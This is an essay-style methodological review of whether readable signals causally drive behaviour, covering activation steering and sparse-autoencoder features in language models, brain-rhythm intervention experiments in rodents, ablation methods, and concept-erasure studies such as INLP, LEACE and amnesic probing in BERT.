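Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, did most of this and got a null result. They studied the *realization effect*, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risks after a paper loss, such as a fall in the value of shares they still hold, and fewer after a realized loss, meaning one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett investigated whether Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, represents the difference between paper and realized outcomes and uses it to choose how much to bet.

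They built a direction at layer 18 from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was realized. The difference was also readable in new prompts. The direction gave the prompt with the realized outcome the higher value in 91% of validation pairs and in 81% of the betting and investment pairs. They then added the direction at the last position in the text while Gemma generated a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5.

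The changes in the table are averages relative to unsteered answers to the same prompts. The second column compares each push with the average gap of 137 between realized and paper prompts in the betting and investment set. This comparison assumes that Walsh and Barkett measured the gap along the same unit-length direction they used for steering.

| Push (a) | Share of the natural gap | Change in wager (francs) | Change in risk preference |
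|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | −36% | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 | 36% | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | 55% | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | 73% | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | 109% | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero in every case. Wagers rose slightly whichever way the researchers steered, which looks more like a general disturbance than an effect of this particular direction. Walsh and Barkett conclude that the model can represent a distinction without using it to decide. They think the direction may track the meaning of the prompt without connecting to whatever produces the numbers.

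They also argue that the pushes were not too weak, because even a weak negative push should have reversed the effect. This isn't convincing, because a push that is too weak to have an effect in one direction will also be too weak in the other. The only negative push they tried was about a third of the natural gap, which was 417 on the prompts used to build the direction, and even the largest push was little more than a third of it.

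The last column also shows slight signs of the pattern they were looking for. Pushing towards "paper" raised the risk preference, and pushing towards "realized" lowered it, by slightly more with each stronger push. The changes are tiny on a five-point scale, and the paper gives no error estimates for them, so they could easily be noise. They are worth checking with more prompts and larger pushes.

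Two things make the null result harder to interpret. First, Walsh and Barkett changed only the last position, so later layers could still use attention to get the original information about the outcome from every earlier position. Second, at a steering strength of −50, 222 of the 648 responses were malformed, meaning they did not contain exactly two numbers. We can't tell how much of this was caused by steering without the rate for unsteered responses.

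As a positive control, Walsh and Barkett steered Gemma while asking it directly whether an outcome was realized or on paper. The share of "realized" answers went from 14% without steering to 20% at +100 and 12% at −100. These shifts are in the right direction but small. Gemma was also close to guessing on this task without steering, with 52% correct, so we can't learn much from the control about whether the method works. Walsh and Barkett acknowledge that their result applies to one model, one layer and one way of steering. The result is good evidence that a readable direction isn't always an easy way to change a model's behavior, but much weaker evidence that Gemma doesn't use information about whether an outcome is realized.

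### Features that respond to inputs and features that change outputs

Other directions do change what a model writes. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf retrained the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder so that its features overlapped less, inserted it into the middle of a Gemma model, and adjusted the rest of the model to work with it. They then replaced a feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". Given a word problem about how many pages Mike writes in a year, the model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the right answer, 624. Since the name changed but the arithmetic stayed correct, the edit probably didn't just disrupt the model in a general way. But the researchers had altered the model to make such edits work, so the original model might not have responded as neatly.

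Part of the reason that some features steer and others don't is that a sparse autoencoder feature has two sides. The autoencoder computes the features' strengths z from an activation x, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

z = TopK(Ex + b_E)

x̂ = Dz + b_D

TopK keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. A feature's row in the matrix E determines which inputs activate it, and researchers usually name the feature by looking at those inputs. For steering, they use the feature's column in D, which is the vector the feature adds to the activation. These equations don't guarantee that later layers will respond to that vector in a way that fits the name.

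Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguished *input features*, which respond to a recognisable pattern in the text, from *output features*, which have a recognisable effect on what the model writes. Few features are good examples of both. For example, a feature that is active on every mention of France may have no intelligible effect when a researcher adds it to the model's activations on a sentence about cooking. Another feature may reliably make the model write in French even though it has no obvious pattern of activation. Researchers who choose features by reading the texts that activate them will therefore often choose ones that steer the model poorly. A direction built from the difference between two sets of prompts, like Walsh and Barkett's, has the same weakness, because the researcher chooses it for how it varies with the input.

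Choosing features by their effect on the output makes steering work better, but it can make the result less informative about the model. At the last layer, each word's score is a weighted sum of the activations, so there is always a direction that raises the score of "Paris". Adding enough of it makes the model answer "Paris" to any question, even if the model's own activations hardly ever vary along that direction. To show that the model uses the signal, the researcher also has to find it in ordinary runs and show that changing it by no more than it varies in those runs is enough to change the answer.

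## Driving and disrupting brain rhythms

Experimenters who disturb a brain rhythm usually change several things at once, whereas a researcher who adds a steering vector knows exactly what she has changed. People who say that "oscillations matter" can also mean at least three things. The *field claim* is that the rhythm's electric field acts on neurons, by ephaptic coupling. The *timing claim* is that the relative timing of neurons' spikes matters, whether or not the field has any effect. The *circuit claim* is only that behaviour depends on the cells and connections that produce the rhythm.

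Suppose a group of inhibitory neurons silences its neighbours every 20 milliseconds. The neighbours then fire in volleys, and a nearby electrode records a rhythm of 50 cycles per second. If an experimenter destroys the inhibitory neurons, the rhythm disappears and the animal may get worse at some task. That result would support the circuit claim but neither of the others, because the neighbours have also lost their inhibition. *Common oscillatory mechanisms across multiple memory systems* cites a real case in which damage to the septal region eliminated the hippocampal theta rhythm and disrupted memory for a foraging task, but the damage may have removed much more than the rhythm.

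Debates about rhythms often conflate the field claim with the timing claim. Scientific American's *Do Brain Waves Conduct Neural Activity Like a Symphony?* describes a session at a neuroscience meeting on whether gamma rhythms are fundamental to the brain or an irrelevant byproduct, like the hum of an amplifier. Jessica Cardin of Yale, arguing the sceptical side, complained of "a lot of beautiful theories without a lot of experimental testing." The scientists agreed that they needed a way to change the phase of an oscillation and the timing of spikes independently, which would be the right way to test the field claim. On the timing claim, though, a rhythm works *by* setting when neurons spike, so the experimenter has to separate the timing of spikes from their number, not from the phase of the oscillation.

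### Communication through coherence

The best-known version of the timing claim is Pascal Fries's hypothesis of *communication through coherence*. Coherence measures how consistent the phase relationship between two signals is at a given frequency, from 0 (not consistent) to 1 (perfectly consistent). As *Enhanced behavioral performance through interareal gamma and beta synchronization* explains the hypothesis, each cycle of a rhythm has a phase when neurons are easy to excite and a phase when inhibition makes them hard to excite. Spikes from another area have the most effect if they consistently arrive in the excitable phase. They can do so if the sending area is also rhythmic, because its regular volleys of spikes pull the receiving area's rhythm into step.

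Two groups of neurons may send spikes to the same receiving area. If the receiver's rhythm is in step with the first group, that group's volleys arrive when the receiver is excitable, while the other group's may arrive when it is inhibited. Attention could therefore select one group over the other without changing any connections or the number of spikes either group sends.

As a rough illustration, let the effect of a spike that arrives at phase θ be

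g(θ) = 1 + 0.8 cos θ

A thousand spikes have a total effect of 1,800 if they all arrive at the best phase (θ = 0), 1,000 if they are spread evenly over the cycle, and 200 if they all arrive at the worst phase. Their effect can therefore differ ninefold depending only on when they arrive.

Most of the evidence for the hypothesis is correlational. According to *More Gamma More Predictions*, several groups have found that attention changes gamma coherence between visual areas. *Enhanced behavioral performance* also cites evidence that gamma influences run mainly from early visual areas to higher ones, and beta influences mainly the other way. These studies used Granger causality, which measures how much one signal's past helps predict another. Despite its name, it measures association. *Attentional selection and communication through coherence*, though broadly sympathetic to the hypothesis,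 acknowledges that definitive causal evidence is still lacking.

### Why gamma might be a byproduct

One objection is that gamma is too unstable to act as a shared clock. *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG* cites Ray and Maunsell (2010) and others, who showed that gamma's frequency changes with visual contrast and running speed. Most scenes contain both high and low contrast, so different patches of visual cortex may oscillate at different frequencies at once. If one patch oscillates at 40 cycles per second and another at 45, they go from in step to completely out of step in a tenth of a second.

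Defenders can reply that the hypothesis only requires the receiving area to be in step with whichever patch attention has selected, and doesn't require the two patches to be in step with each other. Frequencies can also change without disrupting coherence if they change together, as they do across the hippocampus when a rat runs faster. Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck (2023), in *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts*, note that attention and the salience of a stimulus both shift the gamma frequency in the primary visual cortex, V1, so changes in frequency might be part of how selection works. But if contrast has the same kind of effect as attention, it is hard to see how the receiving area would follow a faint object the animal is attending to when a bright one is next to it.

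Gamma may not last long enough to keep a channel open. van Ede, Quinn and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Oscillations*, discuss evidence that beta and gamma activity comes in bursts of one or a few cycles, which look like a continuous rhythm only when averaged over many trials. A burst could open a channel briefly, but it is less clear how bursts could keep one open while an animal holds something in memory. Bursts are also hard to tell from a continuous rhythm, because noise can hide the rhythm's weak parts and make it look like separate bursts. Doelling and Assaneo (2021), in *Neural oscillations are a start toward understanding brain activity*, add that a true oscillator need not be regular. In their simulation, an oscillator driven by slightly irregular pulses still peaked when the next pulse was due. They prefer testing specific models to arguing about whether something is an oscillation.

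The more serious objection is that coherence between two areas is a consequence of communication and not a precondition for it, which Marius Schneider, Martin Vinck and their colleagues argued in 2021. The Max Planck Society's *Coherence turned upside down* (2022) compares this to someone shouting across a street. The sound reaches the other side, so the sounds on the two sides are coherent, whether or not the person there understands the words or hears them over a passing truck.

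The same thing happens in the brain because a voltage recording in the receiving area picks up the synaptic currents that the sender's spikes produce there. In a simplified version, the receiver's recording is the sender's signal multiplied by the strength of the connection, w, plus unrelated activity. If S is the power of the sender's signal at some frequency and N is the power of the unrelated activity, then the coherence (in its squared form) is

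C = w²S / (w²S + N)

With w = 0.3, N = 1 and S = 10, the coherence is about 0.47. Doubling the sender's power, S, raises it to 0.64. At a frequency where S is only 1, the coherence is 0.08. The coherence therefore peaks at the sender's rhythm and rises when that rhythm gets stronger, even if no neuron in the receiving area spikes in response.

This simple version can't explain everything. Attention changes the coherence between V1 and V4, a later visual area, without a corresponding change in power. Dowdall and colleagues attribute this to the shift in the sender's frequency, an explanation within the same general approach. *Brain rhythms define distinct interaction networks with differential dependence on anatomy* (Vezoli, Vinck, Fries and colleagues, 2021) examined 105 pairs of areas and found networks of coherence that did not simply follow where each rhythm was strong. In humans, *Evaluating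 oscillatory mechanisms underlying flexible neural communication in the human brain* (Madan Mohan, Varley and colleagues, 2026) found that the relationship between coherence and communication varied with the brain region and frequency band. This variation is hard to reconcile with a single rule, but the evidence is again correlational.

I think the objection weakens the evidence for Fries's hypothesis more than the hypothesis itself. Researchers calculate coherence from recordings, so it is a measurement in van Bree and colleagues' sense. The process is the arrival of spikes when the receiving neurons are more or less excitable. If ordinary connections would produce coherence anyway, it is poor evidence that arrival times matter, but they could still matter. Coherence and effective communication could also have a common cause. *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal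 Communication* describes a model in which one circuit mechanism produces both, and communication works best at the frequencies where coherence is highest.

A recent dispute about how widespread a rhythm is has little bearing on whether the brain uses it. In 2024, researchers reported a pattern in 14 areas of macaque cortex, with alpha and beta rhythms strongest in the deep layers and gamma strongest near the surface. They suggested that it might be a universal mechanism. The Transmitter's *Dispute erupts over universal cortical brain-wave claim* reports that a critical commentary found the pattern in only about 60% of recordings from other monkeys. The original team's method had found it in 64% of their own, so the two sides partly disagree about what counts as "universal". The team has since revised its method and now reports about 80%. The critics' more damaging finding may be that the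 original method, which uses the pattern to locate layer 4 of the cortex, succeeded in only 8% of recordings from visual cortex, although the two sides located the layer by different means. Even if the pattern appeared in every recording, it could still be a byproduct, since similar anatomy throughout the cortex could produce similar rhythms. Van Bree told The Transmitter that the pattern holds up and invites hypotheses about a causal role for oscillations, which seems about right.

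### Cutting ripples short and making them longer

Experiments on the hippocampus go further because they intervene. When an animal rests or sleeps, its hippocampus produces *sharp wave-ripples*. *Propagation of sharp wave-ripple activity in the mouse hippocampal CA3 subfield* (Schieferstein, del Toro and colleagues, 2024) describes these as events that typically last 50 to 100 milliseconds, in which a fast oscillation of about 150 cycles per second, the ripple, is superimposed on a slow voltage deflection. During many ripples, neurons that fired in turn as the animal ran along a path fire again in a similar order, but much faster. Researchers call this *replay* and suspect that it helps store memories.

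Girardeau, Benchenane and colleagues (2009), in *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory*, trained rats to find food that was always in the same three arms of an eight-arm maze. The rats had three trials a day and then rested or slept for an hour. During that hour, a computer detected each ripple and triggered a 0.5-millisecond electrical pulse to fibres that connect the two hippocampi. The pulse silenced the hippocampal network for less than about 100 milliseconds, which ended the ripple. Control rats got the same pulse 80 to 120 milliseconds later, after the ripple was over. The rats whose ripples were cut short learned the maze less well than the controls.

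The delayed pulse is a good control for most side effects of stimulation. Girardeau and colleagues also found that the pulses did not alter the overall structure of sleep or the global prefrontal firing rate. But the delayed pulse doesn't control for the number of spikes lost, because hippocampal neurons fire several times as fast during ripples as at other times. If a neuron averages one spike per second outside ripples and five per second during them, 100 milliseconds of silence removes an average of 0.1 spikes outside a ripple and 0.5 during one. The memory deficit could come from losing the rhythm, or from losing those spikes and the replay they carry.

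Some researchers choose their words with this in mind. *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning* (2010) reports a similar experiment, and its abstract describes the intervention as disrupting "neuronal activity during ripple events". By contrast, *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* says that such experiments show that sharp wave-ripples are necessary. This is true if "ripple" means the whole event, including its spikes, but the experiments don't show that the oscillation itself is necessary.

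In 2019, experimenters reported the opposite intervention, lengthening ripples in the rat hippocampus. They made neurons there sensitive to light and triggered a 100-millisecond light pulse at the start of each natural ripple, which roughly doubled its length. In control sessions, the same pulse came 400 to 1,000 milliseconds later. The rats had to visit the arms of an M-shaped maze in the order centre, left, centre, right. After a 20-second delay in the centre arm, they had to remember which side they had visited last and choose the other. With longer ripples, they chose correctly more often than with delayed light or no light, and they reached 80% correct sooner. Their returns to the centre, which don't require that memory, did not improve. Cutting ripples short in five of the rats worsened the choices after the delay but not the returns.

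The delayed light also produced a ripple-like oscillation, similar in frequency and duration to a natural ripple, but it didn't improve memory. An oscillation of the right frequency is therefore not sufficient, and neither are some extra spikes. Which neurons fired seems to matter. Light that arrived at a random moment mostly activated the same neurons as a short natural ripple. Light that extended a ripple brought in neurons that had not yet fired, many of which represented places in the side arms, where the rat was about to go. This fits the view that replay of the route helps memory. We can infer little about whether the oscillation contributes anything, because prolonging the ripple prolonged both the oscillation and the replay.

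The results for waking animals are mixed. In *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012) interrupted ripples in animals that were learning to alternate between places and found a deficit that persisted throughout training. In *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, a similar intervention had no effect on how well rats memorised new locations. The researchers in the second study suggest that waking ripples contribute over a longer period than their tasks measured. They also acknowledge that they had no task on which their disruption did cause a deficit (a positive control), so the disruption may not have been effective enough.

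Mice genetically modified to model Alzheimer's disease are another possible exception. *Deficit in hippocampal ripples does not preclude spatial memory formation* reports that they were about as good as normal mice at learning which arms of a maze held food, despite badly impaired ripples. According to *Recognition of post-learning alteration of hippocampal ripples by convolutional neural network*, these mice have ripples at about half the normal rate. That may be enough to learn the task, and the mice also had more ripples in the cortex than normal, which might make up for some of the loss.

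### The same pulse at two phases of theta

Siegle and Wilson (2014), in *Enhancement of encoding and retrieval functions through theta phase-specific manipulation of hippocampus*, varied only the timing of their intervention within the cycle of the theta rhythm. Four mice ran on an H-shaped track. On each trial, a barrier sent the mouse into one of two start arms. The mouse then ran down the central arm and had to choose the reward arm on the same side as the start arm. It could therefore *encode* the reward's location while in the start arm, but had to *retrieve* it from memory while in the central arm.

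Each 10-millisecond pulse of light activated inhibitory neurons in the hippocampus and silenced a nearby excitatory neuron for about 25 milliseconds, a fifth of a theta cycle. A computer triggered one pulse per theta cycle, at either the peak or the trough. Trials with peak pulses, trough pulses and no pulses came in random order. The pulses came only in the start arms in some sessions and only in the central arm in others. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

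| Mouse | Central arm: no pulses | Peak | Trough | Start arms: no pulses | Peak | Trough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 49 | 71 | 58 | 48 | 43 |
| 2 | 52 | 57 | 64 | 60 | 75 | 66 |
| 3 | 50 | 53 | 67 | 62 | 73 | 64 |
| 4 | 72 | 73 | 82 | 56 | 82 | 62 |
| Average | 57 | 58 | 71 | 59 | 70 | 59 |

Trough pulses helped all four mice in the central arm, and peak pulses helped three of the four in the start arms. Siegle and Wilson propose that two inputs to this part of the hippocampus dominate at different phases. Input from the entorhinal cortex carries information about the animal's surroundings, and input from CA3, a neighbouring region, carries stored information. Inhibition at the right phase would suppress whichever input is a distraction at that point in the task. This would also explain why, surprisingly, silencing part of the hippocampus improved performance.

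The reversal between the two parts of the track is the most valuable feature of the design, because it suggests that the effect did not depend only on how many spikes the pulses removed. Pulses at one phase may have removed more spikes, since hippocampal neurons fire more at some phases of theta than at others. If that explained the benefit, the same phase should have been better in both places. The number of pulses per trial was also similar at the two phases, with about 9 at the peak and 8 at the other phase in the central arm, and 46 and 40 in the start arms.

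The experiment has some weaknesses. The pulses came about 21 milliseconds after the computer detected a peak or trough, and their phases varied widely, with a standard deviation of 54 to 63 degrees. The significance tests for individual mice are also too lenient, because Siegle and Wilson calculated the probability of exactly the observed score rather than a score at least that high. With about 50 trials, mouse 4's improvement from 72% to 82% has a probability of 0.04 by their method but about 0.07 by the usual one. Their overall test is better: they shuffled the trial labels 10,000 times and estimated the chance of so consistent a pattern at 0.0001. Still, they tested only four mice, and one did worse than normal with either kind of pulse in the start arms.

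The result is good evidence that the timing of activity within the theta cycle matters, but theta might only mark that timing rather than control it. Some other mechanism could make the two inputs alternate, and their alternation could produce theta. To show that theta organises the inputs, an experimenter would have to shift the rhythm and see whether the inputs shifted with it.

Other experiments have found that the effect of a stimulus depends on the phase of theta. In *Theta-phase-specific modulation of dentate gyrus memory neurons*, activating neurons that belonged to a stored memory produced recall more effectively at the trough of theta than at the peak or at a fixed frequency. *Human hippocampal responses to network intracranial stimulation vary with theta phase* cites work in rodents in which the same electrical stimulation strengthened synapses at the peak and weakened them at the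 trough. This suggests a way for timing to have lasting effects, since the same burst of spikes could store a memory or help erase one, depending on the phase at which it arrived.

### Changing when neurons spike but not how much

The ideal experiment would shift each neuron's spikes by a few milliseconds, enough to destroy their relationship to the rhythm, without adding or removing any, and then measure behaviour. None of the ripple experiments does this. Siegle and Wilson come closest among the studies of behaviour, because comparing the two parts of the track largely controls for differences in the number of spikes. Weak electric fields shifted spike times in brain slices and left the number of spikes almost unchanged, but a slice has no behaviour to measure.

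In people, researchers can control the timing of the stimulus instead. *Interaction between Theta Phase and Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity Simulates Theta-Induced Memory Effects* models an experiment in which people received two rhythmic stimuli, either in phase or out of phase. Memory was better when the stimuli were in phase at a theta frequency of 4 cycles per second, but not at 1.7 or 10.5. The total amount of stimulation was the same in both conditions. The experimenters imposed these rhythms from outside, so the result shows that the brain is sensitive to timing at that frequency, but not that its own theta rhythm affects memory in the same way.

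Changing a visual pattern might also weaken a rhythm while leaving the amount of firing nearly unchanged. *Aligning evidence for the genesis of visual gamma oscillations* reports that when awake macaques looked at striped patterns, small breaks in the pattern, such as a misalignment between the centre and its surroundings, greatly reduced gamma in V1 but modestly raised the average rate of spiking. If V1 needs gamma to pass on information, the animals should be noticeably worse at reporting what is in the centre of a broken pattern. But the break also changes the image, so the test would need a task in which the break is irrelevant.

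A third possibility is to match the spikes afterwards, by choosing which events to compare. *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* (Widloski and Foster, 2025) analyzes 6,580 replays from three rats, detected without requiring a ripple. About 20% had neither a ripple nor a burst of population firing. These replays at first seemed to represent the rat's path less clearly, but they also contained fewer spikes. Widloski and Foster therefore selected replays with and without ripples or bursts so that both groups had the same distributions of spikes per second and active neurons per second. The path was then equally easy to decode from either group.

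So the hippocampus can produce an orderly replay without a ripple. The ripple may still matter elsewhere in the brain, so it isn't necessarily a byproduct. Widloski and Foster found that ripples tended to occur when the replay passed through particular places in the arena, and they propose that a ripple marks parts of an experience for broadcast to the rest of the brain. An experimenter could test this by interrupting replays with and without ripples, matched for spikes, and comparing the effects on memory. If memory suffered only when the interrupted replays had ripples, it would be much harder to attribute the damage to lost spikes.

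Most artificial networks have no rhythm, but a researcher who removes a feature from one faces a similar problem. Suppose an activation has two features at right angles, with strengths 3 and 4, so its length is 5. Deleting the first reduces the length to 4. If the output changes, the cause could be the missing feature or the lower total activity. The researcher could scale the activation back to length 5, but this would also raise the second feature's strength from 4 to 5.

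A better counterpart to moving spikes in time is to shuffle the feature's values among inputs, so that each input gets another's value. Across the whole set, this preserves the feature's average and spread and the activations' average squared length, and removes only the match between the feature and the input. A researcher can then shuffle a different direction with the same spread, much as Siegle and Wilson used the same pulse at a different phase, and check whether the behaviour changes less. However, if the feature normally rises and falls with others, shuffling it alone can produce unnatural activations, as steering can.

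## Removing a signal from a neural network

A network can't run with missing activations, so researchers remove a signal by replacing its value with another. *Zero ablation* sets the signal to zero, *mean ablation* sets it to its average over many inputs, and *resample ablation* sets it to its value on another input chosen at random. If the output then gets worse, the cause could be the loss of the original value or the effect of the replacement.

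*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two effects of removing a signal, *deletion* and *spoofing*. Deletion is the loss of the information the signal carried about the input. Spoofing happens when the replacement value makes later layers treat the input as a different one, or is inconsistent with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training. Only deletion shows how much the model relied on the signal for information.

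### What to put in place of the signal

Suppose a hidden unit is h = 5 + x, where x is +1 or −1 equally often, and the output is y = 3(h − 5), which equals 3x. Setting h to its mean, 5, makes the output 0 on every input, for a squared error of 9. Resampling h gives the right output half the time and its opposite otherwise, for an average squared error of 18. Setting h to zero makes the output −15, far from its normal values of 3 and −3. The average squared error is then 234, so the unit looks 26 times as important under zero ablation as under mean ablation.

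The mean can also be a value that the signal never takes. Suppose h is +1 or −1 equally often and the output is |h|. The output is always 1, so the sign of h makes no difference, but mean ablation sets h to 0 and changes the output to 0. Resampling h from its usual values correctly leaves the output unchanged.

Li and Janson propose *optimal ablation*, in which the researcher searches for the constant that does the least damage:

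a* = argmin_a E[ L( M(x; do(A := a)), M(x) ) ]

Here M(x) is the model's normal output, A is the component, L measures how far the two outputs differ, and E is the average over inputs. In the network that outputs |h|, the search would return +1 or −1, which does no damage. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected damage is an average of theirs, which can't be lower than the smallest.

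Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object sentences from the circuit experiments. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. By their reasoning, most of the damage from zero ablation came from spoofing. They also tried replacing a component's value with its value on a closely matched sentence with different names, which disturbs little else. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was the closest to this method's, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

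The choice between zero and mean ablation may matter more in GPT-2 than in other language models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the damage from the two methods in several models. The two correlated almost perfectly (0.988 or more) in most of them, including Llama and Mistral, but only at 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2. In the models with near-perfect correlation, average activations are very close to zero, so replacing an activation with its average is nearly the same as replacing it with zero. GPT-2's averages are often well away from zero.

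Zero ablation is still sometimes the right test. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero-ablating an attention head removes both its average output and the variation around that average, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation. A unit that equals 5 on every input carries no information about the input, yet later layers may malfunction without it. The model uses such a unit, because changing it changes the output, but mean and optimal ablation would both give it an importance of zero. Those two methods test whether the model uses the *information* in a signal, which is usually the more interesting question.

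### Erasing a property

A property such as part of speech may be spread over many units, so researchers often remove directions instead of components. If w is a direction of length 1, the projection

h′ = h − (w·h)w

removes everything the activation h had along w. For example, if h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). But a probe may still be able to read the property from other directions.

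*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) therefore repeats the step. The researcher trains a linear classifier for the property, projects out the directions it uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left. She stops when the newest classifier does barely better than always guessing the most common label. Only the classifiers she has already trained are guaranteed to stop working. Each round projects out about one direction per label, so 20 rounds with 41 labels can use up to 820 directions. An activation in BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, has only 768 dimensions. Many of the directions overlap, but the erasure can still destroy most of the activation.

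Two later methods need only one step. Both rely on a proof in *LEACE* (2023) that a linear classifier trained with any convex loss, including the usual −log p, can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score on the class's mean activation, so if the means are equal, the classifier has no difference in average score to use.

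*Mean projection* takes the difference between each class's mean and the mean of all the other classes, and projects out those differences together. This makes the class means equal, so the theorem covers it. *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, also makes the means equal but changes the activations as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. Its formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

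where μ is the mean activation, W rescales the activations so that they vary equally and independently in every direction, P projects onto the rescaled directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a property with two values, it removes at most one direction in the rescaled space, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.8, and the class means differ only in the first coordinate. Mean projection turns (2, 2) into (0, 2). LEACE turns (2, 2) into (1.6, 2), because it replaces the first coordinate with the best linear prediction from the second. The LEACE result is more like a natural activation, in which the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together.

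The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose class A has the values −1, −1 and 2, and class B has the values 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average 0, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way learns nothing that separates them. But a unit that assigns values above 0 to class B gets four of the six right, and later layers of a network contain many units of this kind. *LEACE* conjectures that erasing a property so that no nonlinear function can recover it would ruin the activation, unless the person erasing it knows in detail how the data arose.

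### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test whether BERT relies on the grammatical properties that probes can decode from it. They erased one property at a time from the final layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In their first experiment the word was visible in the input, so BERT predicted it correctly 94% of the time before any erasure. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

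| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after erasure (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

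(A dependency label gives a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object.)

A probe could decode phrase boundaries from BERT's internal representations with about 85% accuracy, but word prediction accuracy stayed at 94% after this information was erased. Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT doesn't use the information at this point in the network. The erasure method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), tends to remove too much. That would exaggerate any drop in accuracy, so the method's faults are unlikely to explain why accuracy didn't drop.

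The conclusion depends on the task. Repeating a visible word hardly requires information about where the phrase ends. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% with information about phrase starts removed, and to 56.2% with information about phrase ends removed. Both drops were slightly larger than with random removal. Removing this information from the middle layers lowered accuracy more. BERT seems to make some use of phrase boundaries, but mostly before the final layer.

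Elazar and colleagues also reported that probe accuracy was uncorrelated with importance across the six properties, with a rank correlation of about 0.09. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant. The measure of importance is also confounded, because ranking the properties by damage gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. If we subtract the damage from random removal, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance rises to about 0.58, which isn't significant either.

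In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) avoided this confound by always removing 96 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads. For each of five properties, they removed the heads that mattered most for decoding it. They, too, concluded that probe accuracy doesn't reflect importance. But the rank correlation between the two is 0.7, because part of speech was first by accuracy and third by importance, and the other four properties came in the same order on both lists. Most of the damage also didn't depend on which heads they removed. The model's prediction error rose from 3.42 to 6.94 when they removed random heads, and to between 7.04 and 7.64 when they removed the heads for a property. A single case like phrase boundaries shows that a property can be decodable without mattering much, but these two studies give little reason to think that accuracy and importance are unrelated in general.

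### The rerun with mean projection and LEACE

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. Each cell below gives word-prediction accuracy after the erasure, then after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy was 94.1% with nothing removed.

| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
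|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

When INLP erased dependency labels from BERT, accuracy fell to 8.7%, but removing 779 random directions instead lowered it to 4.7%. The drop is therefore no evidence that BERT uses the labels. Fine part-of-speech tags passed this random-direction control in the original study but failed it in the rerun. INLP's results vary with its random starting point, and it removed 765 directions to erase the tags in the rerun, compared with 585 in the original study.

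LEACE removed 41 directions to erase dependency labels, which left accuracy at 86.8%, compared with 93.7% for random removal. The LEACE results are better evidence for the original conclusion that BERT uses dependency labels and parts of speech, but the effects are much smaller. Erasing dependency labels lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points, compared with 87 in the original result. Erasing fine-grained part-of-speech tags now has the largest effect, about 23 points.

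Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't rerun the test for phrase boundaries or named entities because they couldn't get the data. They expected to learn nothing new from using the better methods in these cases. That seems likely for phrase boundaries at the final layer, but INLP showed an effect for named entities, and it would be useful to know how much of that effect remains with the better methods.

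The random control is also too weak, because it matches the number of directions removed but not how much the activations vary along them. In the rerun, the cosine similarity between the activations before and after removal was 0.97 for 41 random directions, 0.92 for LEACE and 0.83 for mean projection, where 1 means no change in direction. Some of the gap in accuracy could arise simply because LEACE and mean projection change the activations more. A stricter control would remove directions that account for as much variance as the property's directions.

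The second control gives the erased property back. The researchers attach each word's correct label, called the *gold label*, to the damaged activation and retrain the output layer. If the erasure removed only the property, performance should recover. After INLP it recovered to 87.1% for dependency labels, and after LEACE to 96.6%. (Scores can exceed the original 94.1% because the output layer has had extra training and extra information.)

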